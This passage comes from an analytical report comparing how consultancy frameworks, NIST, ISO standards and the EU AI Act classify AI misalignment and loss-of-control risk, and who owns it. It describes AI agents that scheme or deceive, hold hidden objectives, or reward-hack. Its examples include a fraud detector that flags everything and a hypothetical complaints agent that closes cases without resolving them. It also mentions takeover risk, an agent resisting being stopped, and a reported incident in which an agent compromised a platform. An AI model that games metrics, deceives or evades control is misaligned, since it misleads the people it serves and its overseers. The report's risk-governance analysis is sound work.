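The Forum's method turns a value into a norm and the norm into a requirement, then checks whether the system meets it. For a credit-scoring system, the value is fairness and the norm is non-discrimination. The requirement is to train on data from varied groups of people and measure the results, for example by comparing approval rates between groups. Audits check the system for as long as it is in use. The Forum also sets "red lines", things a system must never do, such as making decisions without human oversight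 when those decisions could harm people.

This method is good for showing which values a company has chosen, and leaves a record that auditors can examine. It helps less when values conflict. The Forum tells developers to respect universal human values and also to follow national law, and one of its examples is Thailand's lèse-majesté law, which forbids content that insults the monarch. Many people would say this law violates the universal right to free expression. The Forum's proposed global red lines might settle some of these conflicts, but the Forum doesn't show how they would apply to a specific case.

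The Forum separates human values such as justice and privacy from "operational attributes" such as robustness and transparency, and complains that guidelines for responsible AI often blur the two. This resembles Gabriel's distinction between the normative and technical sides of alignment, but the Forum uses "value alignment" for the whole process, including the engineering. A company that used the term in its risk register would still need to specify which part it meant.

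### Agents with the wrong goals

A chatbot that only writes text can go wrong mainly in what it writes, whereas an agent can also take wrong actions. IBM's *Misaligned actions risk for AI*, an entry dated 27 May 2025, covers this second kind of error, in which agents act against relevant human values, ethical considerations, guidelines or policies. An agent may apply a learned goal to a situation where the goal doesn't fit, use deceptive tactics (which IBM, like researchers, calls "scheming"), or compromise its values to work with another agent.

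These examples are much closer to what alignment researchers mean by misalignment than anything in the original five. But the same entry also covers people using an agent for a purpose it wasn't designed for and agents choosing tools in a biased way, so an employee's mistake and a system's deception could receive the same label. In its one-sentence explanation of why the risk matters, IBM says only that misaligned actions can harm people, without indicating how severe the harm could be.

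The entry is also tagged "value alignment", as toxic output is. IBM's *Agentic AI* slides list over- or under-reliance as an agent risk. It presumably comes under value alignment too, as it does for ordinary output, which would give the category two agentic risks. The slides list "unsupervised autonomy" as a separate risk, so how far an agent acts alone doesn't come under value alignment.

EY, another accounting and consulting network, names three categories of risk in *How to control the three unique categories of agentic AI risk* (2026): lack of human oversight and accountability, "AI goal misalignment", and amplification errors, in which agents pass mistakes to one another and make them worse. Goal misalignment means that an agent pursues the wrong objectives. For example, a fraud detector can engage in reward hacking by flagging every transaction as suspicious to raise its "detection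 rate". An agent's objectives can also shift over time, or it can have hidden objectives that its designers never expected.

Some of EY's examples, like some of IBM's, are ordinary management failures. A company that uses a purchasing agent to evaluate suppliers without checking whether the agent's training still applies has misapplied the agent, but the agent's goal hasn't changed. EY also includes "algorithmic determinism", by which it means relying too rigidly on an agent's decisions when conditions change. Still, "goal misalignment" describes the problem more clearly than "ethical" does.

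EY divides its controls into preventative ones, which limit what an agent can do, and detective ones, which monitor what it does. Preventative controls include restricting the agent's access to tools and data and testing it before deployment. Detective controls include alerts when the agent's behaviour leaves a set normal range, and trained staff who can pause, redirect or shut it down. EY also recommends testing for reward hacking. It uses the word "catastrophic" only for amplification errors, although an agent with a hidden objective and wide permissions could presumably do a lot of damage on its own.

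KPMG is a third network of the same kind, and its UK guide *Deploying trustworthy AI* (March 2026) has no heading for alignment or ethics. The guide has 18 risk categories spread among ten "pillars", such as fairness, security and reliability. Wrong goals come up most directly under accountability, where KPMG warns that AI can "drift from organisational strategy and intended objectives" if nobody owns it throughout its life. Under reliability, KPMG says systems should operate in line with their intended purpose, but the risks listed there are poor maintenance and IT staff who don't fully understand the system. A safety category called "Threat to Humans" covers systems that may be "leveraged or misused" to endanger life, which describes people misusing AI more than AI acting on its own.

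KPMG treats drift as a result of missing ownership. This is useful because an agent without an owner is likely to run unchecked, but it is incomplete because an agent with an attentive owner can still have the wrong goal. The US edition, *Deploying trustworthy AI* (2025), uses the same ten pillars and provides "control considerations" for each risk. The seven-page UK edition lists the risk categories without the controls.

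### Generative AI as operational risk

Basel II, an international agreement on bank regulation, defines operational risk as the risk of loss from failed internal processes, people or systems, or from external events. *Managing the risks of generative AI*, an article in the *Journal of Operational Risk*, applies these four categories to AI that generates text, images or other content.

The study reviewed 76 peer-reviewed articles and used software to group keywords that often occur together. It used these groups to identify five "constructs", or underlying sources of risk: a company that isn't ready for AI, inexperienced people doing risk work, staff use of AI outside official governance, unethical AI, and "innovation drift". The study links these to ten types of risk and then to 36 specific risks, including hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), threats to customers'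 well-being, and loss of control. It maps the results onto the four Basel II categories and recommends that companies use scenarios to model possible losses.

Keyword clusters show which topics researchers write about together, which may not match how losses happen. "Loss of control" is also ambiguous. In a study of functions such as marketing, finance and human resources, it more likely means that companies can't supervise their AI tools than that nobody can stop the machines. The study does give ethics a clear place, because it lists "unethical GenAI" as one of five sources of risk and classifies any resulting loss as operational.

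| Framework and date | Heading | What the heading contains | Controls offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC, undated, in use by 2019 | Ethical; control | Values misalignment; rogue or malevolent AI | Governance and an "Ethical AI Framework" |
| PwC, July 2021 | Enterprise; control | Values misalignment, with business risks; rogue AI, with unintended consequences | Mixed governance team, policies, tests and monitoring |
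| PwC, India, August 2025 | Control risk; AI takeover risk | No further detail | Simulated attacks and assessments, none specific to takeover |
| IBM, February 2025 | Value alignment | Five risks concerning output and users' trust in it | Detectors, recommended actions, human oversight |
| IBM, May 2025 | Value alignment, for agents | Misaligned actions, including deception | Human checks, isolated environments, simulated attacks |
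| World Economic Forum, October 2024 | Value alignment | Ethical principles, laws and social norms | Audits, monitoring, red lines |
| KPMG, March 2026 | Accountability; safety | Drift from objectives; threats to humans | Control considerations, absent from the UK edition |
| EY, April 2026 | AI goal misalignment | Reward hacking, shifting goals, hidden objectives | Access limits, alerts, staff who can stop the agent |
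| *Managing the risks of generative AI* | Four Basel II categories | 36 risks, including loss of control | Scenario-based modelling |

### One complaints agent under every scheme

Suppose the retailer puts an agent in charge of customer complaints and rewards it for every case it closes. A customer writes that her new kettle leaks and asks for a refund. The agent sends a warm apology and marks the case as solved, but it doesn't refund her or anyone else. It closes 900 cases a day, up from 300 under human staff, but customers reopen 40% of them, up from about 5%.

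The frameworks seldom say which person should own a risk, so most of the owners below are inferences from the documents.

| Scheme | Likely heading | Likely owner | Relevant control |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC, older version | Ethical: values misalignment | Ethics lead or AI governance body | Compare the agent's objective with company values |
| PwC, 2021 | Control: unintended consequences, or enterprise: values misalignment | Head of complaints, with a mixed governance team | Test and monitor the agent |
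| PwC, 2025 | Performance or control risk | Team that runs the agent | Continuous risk management |
| IBM, output risks | No good match | Business owner, with approval from risk and ethics officers | Content detectors, which would miss the fault |
| IBM, agent risks | Value alignment: misaligned actions | Business owner, with approval from risk and ethics officers | Human validation of closures |
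| World Economic Forum | Value alignment | People who design and deploy the agent | Define "solved" and survey customers |
| KPMG | Accountability: ineffective AI lifecycle | Named owner of the agent | Human review, with power to override |
| EY | Goal misalignment: reward hacking | Unclear: developer, business leader or team | Reward-hacking tests and alerts |
| *Managing the risks of generative AI* | Processes or systems | Head of operations | Model the likely losses |

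PwC's original definition of values misalignment fits the agent almost perfectly, since an objective the retailer gave it is competing with the retailer's wider values. But an ethics team might have little to add, because nobody at the retailer thinks ignoring a leaking kettle is acceptable. The reward is wrong, and the people who know how to change it probably work in customer service or IT.

IBM's five output risks don't cover the problem. The apology is polite, contains no dangerous advice and would pass any detector for toxic language. It is bad because the agent closed the case afterwards, which a check on the text can't reveal. The later entry for misaligned actions does cover the problem, and IBM's *Getting your organization ready to scale responsible agentic AI* recommends that people validate the actions agents take. A reviewer who looked at 50 closed cases would probably find the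 fault within an hour.

EY's scheme diagnoses the problem most precisely, because its fraud detector has essentially the same fault as the complaints agent. The scheme's alerts would help only if the retailer chose the right number to watch. If it set a normal range for reopened cases, it would get an alert on the first day, but if it tracked only closures, managers might see the jump from 300 to 900 as a success. EY also acknowledges that the owner may be unclear. In this case, the developer trained the agent, a business leader deployed it, and the complaints team used it without stepping in.

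The World Economic Forum's method would work best before deployment. If the retailer had started from respect for customers, it might have written a norm that a case is closed only when the customer agrees it is solved, and then rewarded the agent for meeting that norm. The Basel II categories would encourage the retailer to estimate the cost in repeat calls, lost customers and fines. But they wouldn't settle what to fix, because the failure fits three of them: the target was bad (process), the agent was bad (system), and a manager didn't check (people).

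When a fault is this visible, the heading it falls under probably matters less than whether somebody reads the complaints. Under almost any of the schemes, the retailer would eventually change the reward and require customers to confirm a solution. The schemes differ mainly in who would notice the fault first and whether that person could change the agent.

### Frameworks that mention advanced AI

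None of the risk headings and entries described above uses the term "AGI". PwC comes closest, with rogue and malevolent AI in its older scheme and takeover risk in its newest one. A takeover would require far more capable AI than the retailer's agent, but PwC doesn't say how capable the AI would have to be or how a takeover might happen.

The World Economic Forum covers the subject in part of a sentence, saying that humans remain responsible for the effects of AI "even as these systems become more intelligent than humans and control becomes an issue". It recommends fail-safes and clear rules for human intervention, which work only while people can still intervene.

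Jonker and Gomstyn, in IBM's explainer on alignment, list existential risk among the risks of misalignment, but IBM's Atlas has no such entry. The difference may be reasonable, since the explainer introduces readers to a research field, while the Atlas helps a company assess a particular use of AI. But a risk officer who knew only the Atlas could conclude that value alignment is mostly about rude or careless answers.

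A company could also leave AGI out of its risk register because AGI isn't an event. On that view, EY's entry on hidden objectives and IBM's on scheming agents are better than one on "AGI risk", because staff can look for that behaviour in the systems they already have. But neither entry indicates how the same behaviour would become more dangerous in a more capable system.

### From ethics to operations

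In response to AI agents, corporate frameworks have begun to treat misalignment more as an operational risk, though the change shows more in their controls than in their headings. EY's article is the clearest example of a change in both. It describes misalignment as a technical fault, answers it with access limits and alerts, and directs readers to EY's technology risk teams. IBM kept the "value alignment" heading and put the new agent risk under it. However, IBM's *The evolving ethics and governance landscape of agentic AI* recommends limiting the risks of agents by running code in a secure sandbox, installing guardrails and simulating attacks, which is mostly work for a security team.

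KPMG (2026) still connects agents with ethics, writing in a leaflet about its services that agents' tasks may need "heightened ethical considerations and risk management". PwC's change can't be due to agents, because PwC had moved values misalignment out of the ethical category by 2021, before companies used agents of the present kind. The 2021 page gives no reason for the change of heading.

Some evidence suggests that the people in charge are changing too. PwC (2025) surveyed 310 US business leaders, and 56% said that first-line teams, meaning IT, engineering, data and AI staff, now lead their responsible AI work. PwC reports a move away from shared committees, which can delay projects if they have to review every AI system. The survey covers responsible AI in general, including privacy and bias, so it doesn't show who would deal with a misaligned agent. It also relies on what executives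 say about their own companies. If their answers are roughly right, the complaints agent would now go first to the engineers in many companies, even where the register still lists its fault under values.

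## What do the standards and laws that companies follow say?

Companies have stronger reasons to follow public standards and laws than a consultant's list of risks. Customers may ask for a certificate, government buyers may expect a recognised framework, and regulators can impose fines. The most important texts are two documents from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), two ISO standards and the European Union's AI Act. Loss of control is named mainly in the EU's rules, which require the developers of the most advanced models to assess it.

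### NIST's instruction to stop

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary guidance for any organisation that develops or uses AI. It has four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), and NIST wants companies to include AI risk management in their enterprise risk management.

NIST lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including safety, security, fairness and transparency, but not ethics or alignment. It comes closest to misalignment under safety, where it recommends being able to shut down, modify or intervene in systems that "deviate from intended or expected functionality". That phrase covers any malfunction, including an agent that pursues the wrong goal.

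NIST also says that if an AI system presents unacceptable risks, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until people can manage the risks. This applies, for example, when significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already happening, or "catastrophic risks are present".

Taken literally, this passage is stricter than almost anything in the consultancies' frameworks, but it is hard to apply. A manager can see severe harm happening, and can often see it coming, but a catastrophic risk is only a possibility, and the passage doesn't specify how likely a catastrophe must be for the risk to count as "present". NIST also says its framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so each organisation sets its own limit. A developer that put the chance of disaster at one in a thousand could claim to be following NIST whether it stopped or carried on. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence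 AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) was an attempt at more usable guidance on catastrophic risks, written while NIST was still drafting the framework.

NIST acknowledges that its method has limits. It says a risk isn't high or low just because it is hard to measure, which is a useful warning against scoring an unfamiliar danger as "low" because there are no data. It also concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be "readily applicable" where people haven't settled how much risk to tolerate.

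### Twelve risks of generative AI

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a supplement usually called AI 600-1, applies the framework to generative AI. It lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

- easier access to information about CBRN weapons
- confabulation, NIST's word for hallucinations
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- leaks and misuse of personal data
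- environmental damage from heavy computing
- harmful bias, and outputs that are too uniform
- poor interaction between people and AI, such as over-reliance or emotional attachment
- false or misleading information on a large scale
- cyberattacks, both with AI and on it
- infringement of intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- third-party components that nobody has traced or checked properly

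NIST's list of twelve risks does not include a system pursuing the wrong goal. NIST says it covered only risks that had evidence at the time, and that "speculative risks" from more advanced, future systems "are not considered". Future updates may add risks.

This rule is sensible for a checklist, since a company that worked through every imaginable danger would never finish, but NIST applied it unevenly. It included CBRN weapons even though it cites research in which language models gave minimal help beyond what a search engine provides, and says that existing tools lack some of the capabilities it describes. NIST presumably listed these weapons early because the harm would be severe, and the same reasoning would have supported an entry for loss of control.

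The evidence has also changed since 2024. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models compromised Hugging Face, a platform for AI development. Agents that take harmful actions nobody asked for now seem to meet NIST's test for inclusion.

NIST may be moving in this direction. *NIST AI 600-1*, a reference page, reports that the supplement had not been changed or extended to agents as of early 2026, but mentions a February 2026 NIST initiative that could lead to such an extension. The page is anonymous, so this is weak evidence. Dhiman (2026) adds in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* that NIST is revising the main framework.

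### ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894

ISO publishes its AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the first international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines with which an organisation governs its AI. Unlike with ISO 31000, organisations can be certified against it. A certificate typically lasts three years, with an audit every year.

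Dhiman counts 38 controls in ISO/IEC 42001, under nine objectives. A company has to assess its AI risks and the impact of any system that could greatly affect individuals, groups or society. The impact assessment covers harm to people outside the company, which the definition of risk in ISO 31000 can leave out. But ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't define which risks are high or unacceptable. That depends on the company's circumstances, its contracts and the law. An annex lists possible sources of risk, such as a lack of explainability or a model whose performance drifts over time.

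ISO/IEC 23894, also from 2023, adapts ISO 31000's general guidelines to AI. Its suggested sources of risk include complex environments, hardware problems, lack of transparency and technology that isn't ready for its intended use, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026).

Under both standards, the company writes its own list of risks. A retailer seeking a certificate, like the one in our example, could record that its complaints agent closes cases it hasn't solved, or it could miss the problem. The certificate would show that the retailer has a process for finding and treating risks, but not that the process had found this one. A good auditor might ask how anyone knows the closed cases are solved, but would probably have to think of the question without help from the standard.

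### High-risk uses and systemic risk in the EU AI Act

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and is binding law. It has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models that many of those systems run on.

A system is "high-risk" mainly because of its use. One list covers uses such as hiring, education, creditworthiness checks, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Another covers AI used as a safety component in products the EU already regulates. Providers, the companies that put a high-risk system on the market, must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, document it and allow for human oversight, and deployers also have duties.

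The retailer's hiring tool would be high-risk. Its complaints agent probably wouldn't be, however badly the retailer had set its goal, because handling customer complaints is not on either list. If the agent began to resist attempts to stop it, that alone wouldn't change its legal category. Dhiman notes that scholars criticise the Act for basing a system's level of risk mostly on a list drawn up in advance rather than on how likely and severe the harm would be.

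"Systemic risk" is the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. The companies that provide these models have extra duties. A retailer that only uses one to answer complaints does not have to assess its systemic risk.

### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how providers can meet these duties. Providers must meet the duties but can choose whether to sign the Code, as the people who led the drafting of its safety chapter explain in a statement in *AI Act Documents*, an online collection of texts about the Act. Companies that sign the Code commit to a safety framework for keeping systemic risks at an acceptable level.

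According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must always assess four risks: CBRN threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They analyse how likely and severe each risk is and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, they reduce it and reassess until it is acceptable. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a provider goes through this process before each major decision, such as releasing a model or starting a large training run.

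The Code therefore lists loss of control alongside weapons and cyberattacks. Discrimination and other issues that a company might classify as ethical would mostly fall under fundamental rights, outside the four risks. The Code also separates causes from harms better than most corporate lists do. Ziosi and colleagues describe EU rules that treat both a model's capabilities and its propensities (tendencies to behave in certain ways) as sources of risk. Misalignment would presumably count as a propensity, and loss of control as one possible result.

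The four categories still overlap. Soares reports that experts said the Hugging Face incident illustrated both loss of control and the use of models for cyberattacks. The overlap matters less than it would in a corporate risk register, because the same developer has to assess both risks whichever category the incident falls under.

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers models with systemic risk "and not AI systems", so companies that deploy AI systems benefit only indirectly. Providers of general-purpose models must give certain information to companies that build on them, and those companies can report suspected violations through a channel set up by the European Commission, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. A retailer that wants to know whether the model behind its AI agent resists correction could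 start by asking the provider for this information.

### Enforcement so far

Amendments known as the AI Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. They left the Act with this timetable:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First bans, and a duty to make sure staff understand AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Powers to enforce those duties; rules on labelling chatbots and AI-generated content |
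| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual content |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The strictest rules on advanced AI are enforceable now, while those that would affect most deployers are at least a year away. The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on models. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and order corrections, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of turnover or €15 million.

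The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, whereas Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. Mondaq describes such requests as a tool used before formal proceedings. By late November, the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

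It is too early to know whether this will change how developers deal with loss of control. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code. X has signed only the safety chapter and Meta has signed nothing, but the Act's duties apply to both. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Even with support from a panel of 60 independent experts, this is a small group to check the claims of companies that know far more about their own models.

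### Why the texts can't replace one another

Consultants and software firms often sell crosswalks, tables that match the items in one framework to those in another. Dhiman argues that crosswalks between the ISO, NIST and EU texts hide differences in the texts' legal status, what they govern, and how they define risk.

| Text | Legal status | What it governs | Where a misaligned or uncontrollable system would go |
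|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF | Voluntary | Risk management over a system's life | Safety, with an instruction to stop if risks are catastrophic |
| NIST AI 600-1 | Voluntary | Risks of generative AI | No entry of its own |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, with certification | The organisation's management system | Wherever the company puts it |
| EU AI Act, high-risk | Binding, from December 2027 | Listed uses of AI | Risk management and human oversight, if the use is on a list |
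| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Binding, enforceable since August 2026 | The most advanced models | Loss of control, by name in the Code |

Dhiman suggests that a company keep one set of controls and evidence for all three texts but judge separately whether it meets each one. The retailer could test its hiring tool once and use the results for both an ISO certificate and the AI Act, as long as nobody treated the certificate as proof that the tool was legal. The advice is sensible, but it comes from a single-author preprint, and Dhiman hasn't tested the scheme in practice.

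Dhiman's description of the EU's idea of risk as a fixed list tied to a system's intended purpose is accurate for high-risk uses but not for systemic risk, which depends on the model. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026), in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, note that the Act has different risk management processes for systems and models, so they limit their work to systems. They also regard the two ISO/IEC standards as strong candidates to become harmonised standards, the technical texts that explain how to comply with the Act. European standards bodies have missed the deadline for publishing the full list of these standards. If they adopt the ISO/IEC texts, companies could comply with binding law partly through a process with an open list of risks.

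### Guidance written for agents

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) compares the AI risk categories used by Eticas, an auditing firm, with those in 18 outside frameworks. Bias, privacy and security each had close matches in at least ten of the frameworks, but agentic AI had close matches in only five. ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST AI 600-1 had no match for agentic AI, and the main NIST framework and the EU AI Act had only weak ones.

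Three of the five frameworks deal specifically with agents or have controls for them: the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026, from a software security organisation; the Agentic Profile of the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body; and AIUC-1, a standard that companies can be assessed against. The fourth is IBM's AI Risk Atlas. Galdon Clavell and colleagues write that only these four have direct coverage and that all date from 2025 or later, but their table also shows a close match with AIR 2024, an academic list of risks drawn from laws and company policies.

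The crosswalk probably exaggerates the gap, although some gap is plausible because standards take years to write and companies adopted agents much faster. Eticas staff judged the matches by hand against the firm's own categories, and the firm sells audits that fill such gaps. The crosswalk shows no match between agentic AI and the AI Risk Repository, even though the Repository has a subdomain for AI pursuing its own goals. The AI Act articles that Galdon Clavell and colleagues name as their strongest matches all concern systems rather than models, so the crosswalk may give little weight to the Act's rules on loss of control.

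OWASP and the CSA are security organisations, and the OWASP entries that Galdon Clavell and colleagues mention include tool misuse, memory poisoning (planting false information in what an agent remembers) and unsafe code execution. These entries suit a company that mainly worries about an attacker taking over its agent. They suit the complaints agent less well, because nobody attacked it and it used its tools as its reward encouraged. Eticas's own category partly covers such cases, with examples that include an agent that has permission to delete files and interprets an instruction too broadly. But Eticas puts "alignment with expected behavior" under reliability, and "loss of meaningful human control" in a separate category that it hasn't yet published.

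### Were the standards written for narrow AI?

Ziosi and colleagues see a more fundamental problem than missing entries. They argue that most standards for AI risk were written for narrow systems, which do one job, and that some steps in those standards don't work well for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. They list open problems at each stage of the risk process but don't propose solutions.

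The first difficulty is scope, because existing standards call for a company to state a system's purpose and boundaries. A scheduling tool has a clear purpose, but a general-purpose model can write code, give medical advice or run a company's servers, and its developer can't foresee every use. ISO/IEC 42001 also calls for organisations to identify their role, such as producer, provider or customer. A company that retrains a purchased model and sells the result may be all three.

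Companies also have to decide how much risk to accept. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should be no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which trigger safeguards when a model can do certain dangerous things. Crossing a threshold shows that harm is possible, but not how likely or severe it would be. Some developers also measure only the risk a model adds compared with an earlier or rival model. If each model is slightly riskier than the last, the total risk can grow a great deal without any single release looking unacceptable.

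Evidence is also scarce. Engineers traditionally look for ways a system could depart from its design, and they use long records of past failures to estimate how well each control works. Many controls for frontier AI are new and have no such record. Databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports and can't include kinds of accidents that haven't happened yet.

Defenders of process standards usually say the standards are open-ended on purpose. NIST says its framework is "designed to address new risks as they emerge", and ISO/IEC 42001 lets each company list its own risks. A standard that named today's dangers would soon be out of date, they argue, while a good process can cover misaligned agents as easily as it covered phishing emails. On this view, a company that leaves misalignment out of its risk register has misapplied a sound standard.

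The reply is right about the list. The NIST framework lets a company add loss of control to its register, and a fixed list has drawbacks, as AI 600-1 shows. But the later steps are less open-ended. A company needs some estimate of a risk's likelihood and harm to score it, and a limit to accept it. The retailer could estimate a 10% yearly chance of a data leak because many companies have had one. Nobody has comparable figures for losing control of a highly capable system, so that entry would have no score. The reply also assumes that the people filling in the list know what to look for, and many of them will be working from corporate frameworks that describe value alignment as polite output.

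The existing standards work reasonably well for a company that deploys AI for a limited task. The retailer knows what its complaints agent is for, can count the cases that customers reopen, and can set a limit of 5%. Ziosi and colleagues' criticism applies mainly to developers of frontier models and to deployers that give an agent wide permissions and a vague job. Those companies need methods for estimating rare and severe harms, and adding a line to the risk register doesn't provide them.

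## What happens to a risk when the ethics function owns it?

A company that classifies value alignment as an ethical risk will probably assign it to its ethics function, which is the board, office or team that reviews uses of AI against the company's values. These bodies can stop a company from using AI for a bad purpose, and some have done so. They have much less influence over how a model behaves once it is running, which is when a wrong goal causes harm.

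### How an ethics review works

A typical ethics review starts from a short list of principles, such as fairness and privacy. A team that wants to use AI answers a questionnaire about its plan, and a reviewer compares the answers with the principles. The reviewer approves simple cases and escalates harder ones to more senior people. At the top, a board approves the plan, adds conditions or refuses it.

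IBM says its AI Ethics Board, now called the Responsible Technology Board, received its mandate in 2019. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that IBM originally committed to a board that would "discuss, advise and guide". IBM now describes a stronger role, in which the board "oversees governance and decision-making" on AI.

According to IBM, a group of senior leaders called the Policy Advisory Committee oversees the AI ethics board and helps set the company's strategy and risk tolerance. The chief privacy and trust officer and the global leader for AI ethics co-chair the board. Each business unit has "focal points", employees trained in AI ethics who look at projects first. IBM needs them because a central board couldn't oversee more than 345,000 employees in over 175 countries by itself, according to Santa Clara University.

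Reviewers consider what type of data went into the technology, who will use it and where, and whether someone could put it to a harmful second use (IBM, 2024). *What should an AI ethics governance framework look like?*, Reed's article on IBM's site, summarises a case study by the research firm Gartner and lists further checks. Reviewers consider whether the system could cause harm or violate anyone's rights, whether it complies with privacy law and industry rules, and whether it meets IBM's principles of fairness, transparency, explainability, robustness and privacy. They also compare the project with earlier cases and with a list of uses that always need the board's approval. A focal point can clear a low-risk project alone, while a higher-risk one gets a formal assessment and goes to the board.

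IBM built this process by extending its privacy programme, so it did not have to invent new procedures. This may also explain why several of the questions concern data and users.

Suppose the retailer had asked these questions about its complaints agent before launch. Staff would have answered, correctly, that the agent handles names, addresses and complaints, deals with customers, and is meant to resolve their problems. None of the published questions is about what the agent is rewarded for. A careful reviewer might have thought of the reward for closing cases when considering "could it cause harm?", but a focal point could also reasonably have cleared the agent as low-risk, in which case the board would never have seen it.

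### What an ethics board can decide

The best public record of such boards' decisions is a Reuters report published in Insurance Journal, *How Big Tech Ethics Panels Are Putting Brakes on AI* (2021). Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a client asked IBM to customise facial recognition to spot fevers and face coverings. IBM's ethics board, which then had about 20 department leaders, declined because manual checks would do the job and intrude less on privacy.

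A financial firm wanted to use AI from Google's cloud business to help decide whom to lend money to. An ethics committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers voted unanimously against the project because a system that learned from past lending could repeat past discrimination. The committee then ruled out all deals involving creditworthiness until researchers had made progress on the problem. Google's cloud business had expected this market to be worth billions of dollars a year.

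After more than two years of debate, Microsoft's panel allowed the full release of software that imitates a person's voice from a short sample. It required customers to prove that the speaker has consented and to get trained staff's approval for each purchase.

These panels had real power, at least in the cases their companies chose to describe. The report relies on interviews with the companies' own ethics chiefs and doesn't give the number of projects the panels approved. Critics quoted in it doubt that an internal committee can be independent.

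All three decisions were about whether to offer a technology and on what terms. An ethics board at a company that buys its models can make the same kind of decision by refusing a use, requiring a human check, or making a purchase depend on evidence from the supplier.

The retailer's ethics board has little control over how the model learned to behave. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (Sarkar and Faik, 2026) describes the choices that go into aligning a model, such as who rates its answers, what instructions the raters get, how their disagreements are settled, and which principles and benchmarks to use. A company that deploys the model may control some of the inputs, such as the customer conversations it uses for further training, while the developer controls the alignment algorithm. The board couldn't change the developer's choices or run the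 tests that the supplier left out.

IBM, Google and Microsoft are unusual because they develop their own models. IBM, for example, says it built governance into the "data and model factory" behind its Granite models. An ethics board at such a company could in principle influence training, so the best-known examples probably make ethics boards look more powerful than most are.

### The 2024 survey of ERM and AI ethics

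McGrath, Hevner and de Vreede (2024), in *Managing Ethical Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Business Applications*, asked how companies connect AI ethics with enterprise risk management. They recruited respondents in the United States through Prolific, an online research panel. From 2,047 responses to a screening survey, they selected people with some responsibility for AI at organisations that were developing it and had at least 100 staff. They invited 277 of them and received 206 valid responses.

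The preprint, which had not been peer reviewed, calls these organisations large, although many people would call a firm with 100 staff medium-sized. The survey was anonymous, so two respondents could have worked for the same company, and the counts of "organisations" are counts of people.

McGrath and colleagues draw four gaps from the answers:

- Companies have ethical principles but don't turn them into practice.
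- They assess AI systems at fixed times, although the systems and their surroundings keep changing.
- Their ERM gives more weight to economic risks than to ethical ones.
- When somebody finds an ethical risk, no solution is ready.

The first gap has the strongest evidence. About 70% of respondents said their organisation had documented its principles and 57% said it trained staff in them, but only 42% said it monitored and enforced them. Just 65 respondents said ethical practices were part of daily work.

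The third gap matters most for the question of ownership, but it has less evidence behind it. The questionnaire covered the benefits companies expect from AI and the processes they use to manage its risks, but McGrath and colleagues don't report any measure of how ERM scores an ethical risk against a financial one. They argue from the standard ERM categories (financial, operational, strategic and compliance), which leave ethics out. Their conclusion is plausible, because a process designed to protect a company's objectives will tend to put the company's losses first, but it rests mostly on reasoning about how ERM works.

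Only 75 respondents said their organisation used ERM for AI risks, while 150 said it used technology processes, and 33 gave both answers. Nearly two-thirds of respondents didn't report using ERM for AI. In their organisations, an AI risk might never have been ranked against the company's other risks, whatever category it was listed under.

McGrath and colleagues recommend adding ethical risk to ERM as a separate category, supported by continuous monitoring and a database that links each known risk to practices that reduce it. The database would help more than the category because it would give the risk's owner actions to take.

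### A group with more than 50 businesses

*An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reports an assessment of a multinational with more than 50 largely independent business units, carried out from June 2024 to May 2025. The company is presumably LVMH, the luxury goods group, which employs five of the nine authors. The other four are at Stanford University. The researchers interviewed staff, collected written answers and read internal documents. They didn't examine code or test any system, and they covered only AI that the group had developed itself.

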